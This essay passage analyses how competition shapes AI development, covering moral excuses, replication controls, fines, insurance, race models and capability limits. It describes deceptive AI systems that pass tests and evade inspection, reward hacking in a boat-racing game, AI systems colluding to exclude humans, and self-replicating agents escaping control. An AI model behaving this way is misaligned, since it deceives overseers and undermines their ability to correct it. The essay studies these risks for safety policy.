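Patel replied that Nazis were human, and nobody would have been comfortable handing power to a generation of Nazis just because they were the next generation. He compared shaping AI to raising children. Good parents do not plan their children's careers, but they try to teach them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton doubted that there are universal values everyone can agree on. Patel answered that parents teach their children well without settling that question. Developers who do not try to shape a system's values will still influence them through the training data they choose.

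According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. If some systems can suffer or have interests, people would have duties towards them. Those duties might forbid cruelty or creating such systems just to make them work. They would not by themselves require people to give up power, just as children's rights do not require adults to let them govern.

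### "If I don't, someone else will"

Some people accept that an outcome is bad but deny that they do anything wrong by contributing to it. An engineer at an AI company might say that the dangerous system will be built anyway, so it makes no difference who builds it. This excuse is different from claiming that the outcome is acceptable, because contributing to an acceptable outcome would need no excuse.

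Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines the excuse through a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks the research should not happen but knows that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover observed that the same defence would cover a hired killer or a concentration camp guard. But the defence is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts only by their consequences, as Glover was inclined to do.

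Glover's answer was to look at all the consequences. A scientist who refuses the job could do useful research instead, which the person who takes it might not have done. Refusing on principle could make the work less respectable among other scientists, and would let the scientist campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to deceive colleagues every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of their life. Glover admitted that these effects will not always be decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might still have a stronger case for accepting the job than for refusing it.

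Glover also described "spirals", in which each person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same way. For example, a small party that loses votes looks less likely to win and so loses more. AI companies may be in a similar spiral, since each company that joins a race gives the others more reason to think they must join too.

Replacement is rarely complete. If an engineer turns down a job and the company takes three months to fill it, the company loses three months of work. If it hires from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy. The excuse that someone else will do the job is weakest where skilled people are scarce, which is where companies try hardest to recruit them.

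Making a small difference is also not the same as making none. Glover imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one plate, each has clearly harmed somebody. If each takes one bean from every plate, no villager notices what any single bandit took, but all the plates still end up empty. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch. Similarly, if a thousand engineers together weaken an industry's safety standards, each has contributed, even if their own part was too small to notice.

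Some people would refuse the job even if refusing changed nothing. Glover named this attitude after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admired people who live this way but did not think they always act rightly, because their refusal to take part may leave other people worse off.

AI companies often say that they must build powerful AI because a less careful company would otherwise build it first. This sounds like the scientist's excuse but conflicts with it, because it claims that the company's choice makes a difference. That claim needs evidence that the company is more careful and that its participation does not speed up the others. A company cannot defend the same decision by claiming both that its choice changes nothing and that its choice makes the world safer.

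### What inability excuses

A related defence appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers usually associate with Immanuel Kant. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if people cannot prevent selfish AI systems from taking over, they are not to blame for failing to do so.

The principle has no bearing on whether the outcome is good. A doctor who cannot cure a patient has done nothing wrong when the patient dies, but the death is still a loss. Being unable to do one thing also removes only the duty to do that thing. The doctor can still relieve the patient's pain, and a government that could not stop a change in AI might still be able to delay it, compensate the people who lose by it, or prevent its worst forms.

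Being unable to prevent an outcome also doesn't give anyone a reason to help bring it about. Anyone who calls an outcome unavoidable and then urges people to hasten it, as the Mechanize essay does, needs a separate argument that sooner is better.

Perhaps Sutton means only that it is pointless to be miserable about what nobody can change. This is old Stoic advice, and often good, but it recommends calm rather than pride. It also applies only once people know what they cannot change. Moore thought evolutionary theory could help ethics in this modest way, by showing what is possible and how to achieve it.

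### From "selfish" to "bad"

People can also make the opposite inference, that something is bad because it wins in competition. In 1988 the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams argued that Huxley had not gone far enough, and that natural selection was immoral and not just indifferent to morality. But selection has no intentions to condemn. People can judge only its results, which include parental love as well as parasites.

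Hendrycks's use of "selfish" invites the same mistake. His definition would cover a model that displaces its rivals in hospitals because it discovers new antibiotics. Most readers hear "selfish" as a criticism, but nothing in this example deserves one. A worker ant that dies for its colony is altruistic in the biological sense, even if it dies helping to exterminate a neighboring colony. A writer who concludes that a "selfish" system is harmful therefore has to show who is harmed and how.

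Describing competition as ruthless can also seem to justify ruthless responses. If careless companies will win unless somebody stops them, a company that thinks it is careful may decide to race ahead of them. Racing is justified only if that company's victory would improve the outcome enough to outweigh the danger added by its own haste, and its rivals' ruthlessness does not show that it would.

The same fear can make people want to concentrate power. Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* discusses the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that human values are fragile, so that a powerful optimiser with slightly wrong values would create a future worth almost nothing. Carlsmith points out that people's values also differ. Someone who took the argument to its limit would trust nobody else with the future and conclude that the only safe dictator was themselves, or even only their present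 self, since reading a book might change their values. Carlsmith says Yudkowsky does not believe this, but thinks the reasoning tends somewhat in that direction.

Assadi warns, more practically, that if a world government became a tyranny, there would be no outside world to compare it with and no rival to punish its failures. If competition had a 30% chance of destroying half of the future's value, the average loss would be 15%. A world government that removed this risk but had a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that destroyed almost everything of value would cause an average loss of nearly 20%. If the chance of tyranny were 5%, the world government would be the better choice.

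## What could weaken or redirect selection pressures

A world government would be the most drastic way to stop competition from determining what AI becomes, but there are many milder ways. In the earlier example, deceptive systems spread because people copied them 10% more often than candid ones and corrected too few of the copies. People could change that result by restricting copying, correcting more copies, rewarding different systems, or easing the competition that leads companies to cut corners.

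### Restricting copying

Müller and colleagues want rules that "gate replication". In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's release, they say the reproduction of AI systems must stay under "absolute and complete" centralised human control. They want complete control because they think anything weaker favours the systems best at escaping it.

*Robot Evolution*, an article on the ethics of machines that produce offspring, describes a possible form of central control. Robots would reproduce only in one or a few centres, where 3D printers and automated assembly lines would build their offspring. Staff could keep count of the robots, limit daily production, test new robots before release, and halt the process with a "kill switch".

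This suits robots, which need parts and a factory, but software needs only a computer, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weights model can copy it freely. Absolute control would therefore mean policing computers as well as AI companies, and it would come too late for the models people have already downloaded.

Rana and Singh make a narrower proposal. They would check whether a system, together with the software around it, can create new instances of itself, pass on changes to its instructions or memory, produce variations, undergo selection, and reach outside resources such as cloud computers. A system that could do all of this might start a lineage, which most chatbots cannot do. Developers of high-impact agents would have to record each system's ancestry, be able to revoke any variant, and stop agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves unsupervised. These rules would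 not affect most AI products, but they would constrain only developers who obey the law.

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and says people will also need domesticated AI systems to hunt down feral ones. These domesticated systems might have to find and disable software on other people's computers, so one that malfunctioned could be as dangerous as the feral systems.

Hendrycks advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems survive. For example, a system with a right not to be deleted would stay in the population however it behaved. He also advises against building systems that can suffer. If developers built such systems anyway, withholding rights from them could become a serious wrong.

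### Rewarding different systems

Fines can remove the advantage of breaking rules. In the earlier example, a fine of $10,000 cancelled the gain from an illegal shortcut when the authorities caught one violation in ten. If they caught one in five, $5,000 would be enough. Better detection is especially useful when a company couldn't pay the fine that would otherwise be needed.

Compulsory insurance could help when the possible damage exceeds a company's worth. In the earlier example, the owners of such a company saved money by skipping a $200 million precaution. An insurer would have to charge about $1 billion to cover the one in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage. It could charge far less if the company took the precaution, so the owners would take it.

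However, no ordinary insurer could pay out $1 trillion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, one anonymous expert suggests that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The members could set minimum standards and police one another. A mutual of a few AI companies could not cover the largest disasters either, but each member would have a reason to inspect the others because it would share the cost of their accidents.

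Even without new laws, buyers can change which AI products are profitable. A government that buys AI for hospitals and tax offices could refuse products whose makers do not allow inspection. It could also withhold part of the payment until it knew how well the system had worked, which would favour systems that perform well over time instead of those that make a good first impression.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris favours objective tests based on a well-defined computational task. For example, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof, and persuasion will not get a false one accepted.

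Even an objective score can measure the wrong thing. Hendrycks describes an AI agent that researchers trained to maximise its points in a boat racing game. Boats earned points by hitting targets along the course, so the agent went round in circles, hitting the same three targets. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, yet it outscored agents that followed the course. The score did not depend on a human judge, but it rewarded hitting targets when the designers wanted a fast race.

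Harris finds that if benefit to humans is correlated with fitness and cannot fall below some limit, the benefit settles at the level that maximum fitness predicts. Without such a limit, the outcome can be catastrophic even at maximum fitness. Suppose that 999,999 of a million top-scoring systems each do one unit of good, and the remaining one does ten million units of harm. The average is then about nine units of harm per system. Developers therefore need to test for the worst a system can do. They can also limit the harm by restricting what any one system controls.

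Withdrawing a bad reward may not undo its effects. Hendrycks retells an anecdote in which the British government in colonial Delhi paid for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the money, and when the payments stopped, they released the snakes. Similarly, a developer that stops rewarding flattery still has models descended from the ones that flattered best.

### Correcting AI systems

Correction can eliminate deceptive systems even when deception gives them an advantage. In the earlier example, they died out once developers corrected more than about 9.1% of the deceptive copies each round. Hendrycks discusses several ways to find and block bad behaviour from inside a system.

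One possible safeguard is an "artificial conscience", a separate module that examines the actions an agent is considering and removes the immoral ones. It works even when nobody is watching, provided the agent cannot disable it. But competition can also select against the safeguard. If the module blocks 95% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, a company that switches it off will get slightly more work done. Companies that leave it on will be at a disadvantage unless customers or inspectors can tell whether it is on.

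Researchers can also try to work out how a neural network reaches its decisions, or train other networks to inspect it for deceptive plans. This could expose systems that behave well only during tests. But if developers retrain a system until the inspection no longer detects deception, they may get an honest system or one whose deception the inspection misses. As a precaution, they can keep a different inspection method out of training and use it only as a final check.

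Hendrycks also worries about systems that pursue a single goal too far. He suggests that an AI system could simulate a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. In his example, utilitarians hold 40% of the seats, and Kantians and virtue ethicists hold 30% each. The utilitarians might want to replace humanity with happier digital minds, which the Kantians would oppose. The two groups could agree to spare humans and make them as happy as possible. A moral parliament would reduce the danger from any one mistaken theory, but it would not help against a rival company whose agents lacked one.

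Hendrycks concludes that internal safeguards are "necessary but not sufficient", partly because evolutionary pressure may find ways around them.

### AI systems that restrain one another

Correcting each system separately is also not enough if the systems work against one another. Hendrycks gives a human example from 2010, when the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign urging Americans to eat more cheese while another federal agency urged them to eat less saturated fat.

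He proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that would cooperate against any system that tried to dominate or exploit the others. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and the idea comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans formed coalitions against would-be tyrants. Weapons helped because they made a strong man vulnerable to weaker ones.

A coalition like this works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined. Nine equal systems could restrain a tenth, but not if the tenth controlled 60% of the computing power. The members could also collude against people. Hendrycks himself expects AI systems to trade favours with one another and eventually leave humans out, so his Leviathan would need some lasting reason to protect us.

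Hendrycks looks to symbiosis for a way to counter selection pressures. The algae inside coral give it up to 90% of the organic material they produce, and receive shelter and nutrients in return. Similarly, developers might design AI systems that could function properly only if humans were doing well. Hendrycks admits that this dependence would be artificial and that AI systems might eventually evolve to get around it, but he thinks it could still be useful in the short term.

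### When regulating a race helps

Governments could instead regulate the companies, but this does not always help. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used evolutionary game theory to work out when it does. In their model, companies earn something at each development step as they race towards a large prize, such as market dominance. Safe companies pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe companies skip them and move at a higher speed s, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. They also earn nothing from a step if somebody discovers their conduct. Companies tend to imitate those that earn more.

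In a short race, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Suppose the prize is 100 and unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two safe companies tie and get 50 each. Two unsafe companies also tie, but they finish in two-thirds of the time. The model counts earnings per unit of time, so each unsafe company's share is worth 75, unless it has a setback and loses that share. An unsafe company racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150, with the same risk of losing it, and the safe company gets nothing. The table shows average earnings.

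| Chance of a setback | Each of two safe companies | Each of two unsafe companies | Unsafe company against a safe one | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe development, which also earns the companies more |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe development, although both would earn more if both were safe |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe development, which also earns the companies more |

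Companies do better if all of them are safe when

p > 1 − 1/s

but safe development spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. The 3 appears because, before adjusting for speed and risk, an unsafe company wins three times as much as a safe one if each meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. An unsafe company wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe company wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

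Han and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds, 33% and 78%, the dilemma zone. In a short race, a rule against unsafe development helps only in that range. Above it, companies develop safely anyway, and below it, the rule slows them down for little benefit.

That last conclusion depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the main model, a disaster harms only the company that caused it, and in other versions the racers share the damage. At a 20% risk, two unsafe companies together earn 20 more than two safe ones. But if each disaster also did 100 worth of harm to outsiders, the average harm to them would be at least 40, and a rule against unsafe development would help even outside the dilemma zone.

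In the model, regulation matters more when more companies compete. In a short race with several companies, safe development never spreads by itself, because a single unsafe company can beat all the careful ones. In a very long race, the earnings at each step matter more than the final prize, and safe development usually spreads. The main danger is then excessive caution. When the risk is low, less monitoring is better in the model because it lets companies innovate faster.

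Dividing the prize differently would also change the result. Suppose the companies agree that the winner gives the loser 40% of the prize. At a 60% risk, an unsafe company then averages 36 against a safe rival, less than the 50 it could earn by being safe. The safe rival averages 24 instead of nothing. Safe development then spreads, as it does in this example whenever the loser's share is above a third. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such research, notes that most existing models assume the winner takes everything. It leaves open how users' trust or public scandals would change companies' behaviour.

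### People playing the race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar game against one another. In each round, players chose safe development, which took them one step forward, or unsafe development, which took them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units. A winner who had always played unsafe then faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had played unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

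The data supported neither of the researchers' predictions: that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would affect their choices.

Exploratory analyses suggested that players responded to each other. Among players who had just played safe and were level with their rival, the odds of playing unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, those further ahead tended to play safer next, but the association was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those who were ahead tended, if anything, to play unsafe more often.

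Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation. Their experiment did not test this, because every pair competed under the same rules, with no remedy such as inspections. But raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference, which is a reason not to rely on penalties alone.

Companies that let AI systems plan their strategy might behave differently again. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts leading language models in the same kind of race. It reports that the models follow extreme policies and that people vary more.

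### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies limit the race themselves by capping how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. According to Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

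A limit like this makes a lead less valuable, because a company that reaches it first has to stop and satisfy others before going further. But it requires a way to measure capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December, Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it to set limits would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

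As in the boat race problem, a company could keep its model's score just within the limit while improving abilities the score does not capture. The limit would then favour models whose capabilities are hard to measure, which could leave regulators knowing less than before. A wide range of tests would be harder to game, though companies might find it harder to agree on them.

AI developers may not agree to pace development at all. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how difficult it is to pace AI, let alone get every leading developer to do so together. Assadi describes one obstacle. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources accordingly and avoid fighting, but the weaker country has to worry that the stronger one will use its larger share to demand more. An AI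 company might likewise fear that a rival will use the time an agreement provides to prepare to break it.

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve this problem by showing one another their code to prove that they will keep their promises. Assadi is not convinced, because if those systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their code no better than we understand our brains.

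A law can bind companies that do not trust one another. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, none of which had become law. Each would set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a kind of harm that buyers have little reason to punish. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

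National laws leave foreign rivals free to continue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but is difficult to apply beyond national borders. It adds that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

Britain hopes for international cooperation through a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the UK Prime Minister's Office, lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks among the compact's aims. Disclosure alone could help considerably, because in Katja Grace's game a little suspicion was enough to make both players build dangerous AI. Reliable information about a rival could prevent that, but a statement of principles without inspections would not provide such information.

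### What one actor can do alone

Some remedies work even if only one organization or country adopts them. A hospital that refuses careless diagnostic systems protects its own patients whatever other hospitals do. A company that inspects its models makes them safer, and may sell more of them if customers value reliability. A country with a large market can require every seller, including foreign ones, to meet its standards, although it cannot control what they sell elsewhere.

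A leading developer can also accept some delay without an agreement. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps are much less burdensome than the open-ended pause that Anthropic earlier promised and then dropped. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a "speed limit" on AI development.

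A company acting alone achieves much less when one failure anywhere can harm everyone. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of accidentally releasing a self-replicating agent. The chance that at least one does so is 41%. If one company eliminates its own risk, that chance falls only to 34%. A ban on such agents or a limit on capability therefore works only if nearly every capable developer complies. Companies also need to agree in advance to share the prize, because one that expects to win has little reason to volunteer later.

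### The costs of control

Remedies that weaken competition also weaken its benefits. OpenAI says that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". A large company can afford expensive tests more easily than a small one can. A mutual insurer could refuse to cover newcomers, and companies that meet to agree on limits could also agree on prices.

Central control over copying would concentrate power even more, because whoever held it would decide which AI systems everyone else could use. Hendrycks warns that a repressive regime could build its values into a powerful AI system and use it for surveillance, making the regime almost impossible to replace.

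Caution can also delay useful technology. Boudry attributes tens of thousands of cases of stunted growth and blindness to the ban on Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency.

Under a world government, stagnation might last. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that stagnation could help a global totalitarian state survive, because its rulers would find it easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes threaten their power. Assadi suggests that promoting cooperation among states may be more promising than promoting a world government. Fines and purchasing rules need even less central power, so objections to a world government do not apply to them.

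Assadi also doubts that people can do much about the long-run effects of competition. He measures tractability by how much people's best reasonable effort would reduce the chance of a bad outcome, compared with no effort. If effort reduced the chance from 30% to 28%, the tractability would be two percentage points. He expects it to be lower than for more immediate risks. The danger is greatest if competition usually overrides deliberate decisions, but then a decision to stop it would probably fail too.

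This is a good reason to be modest about steering the next million years, but a weaker objection to measures with nearer aims. A fine can succeed by making one harmful practice unprofitable, even if competition continues, and regulators can check within a few years whether it has done so.
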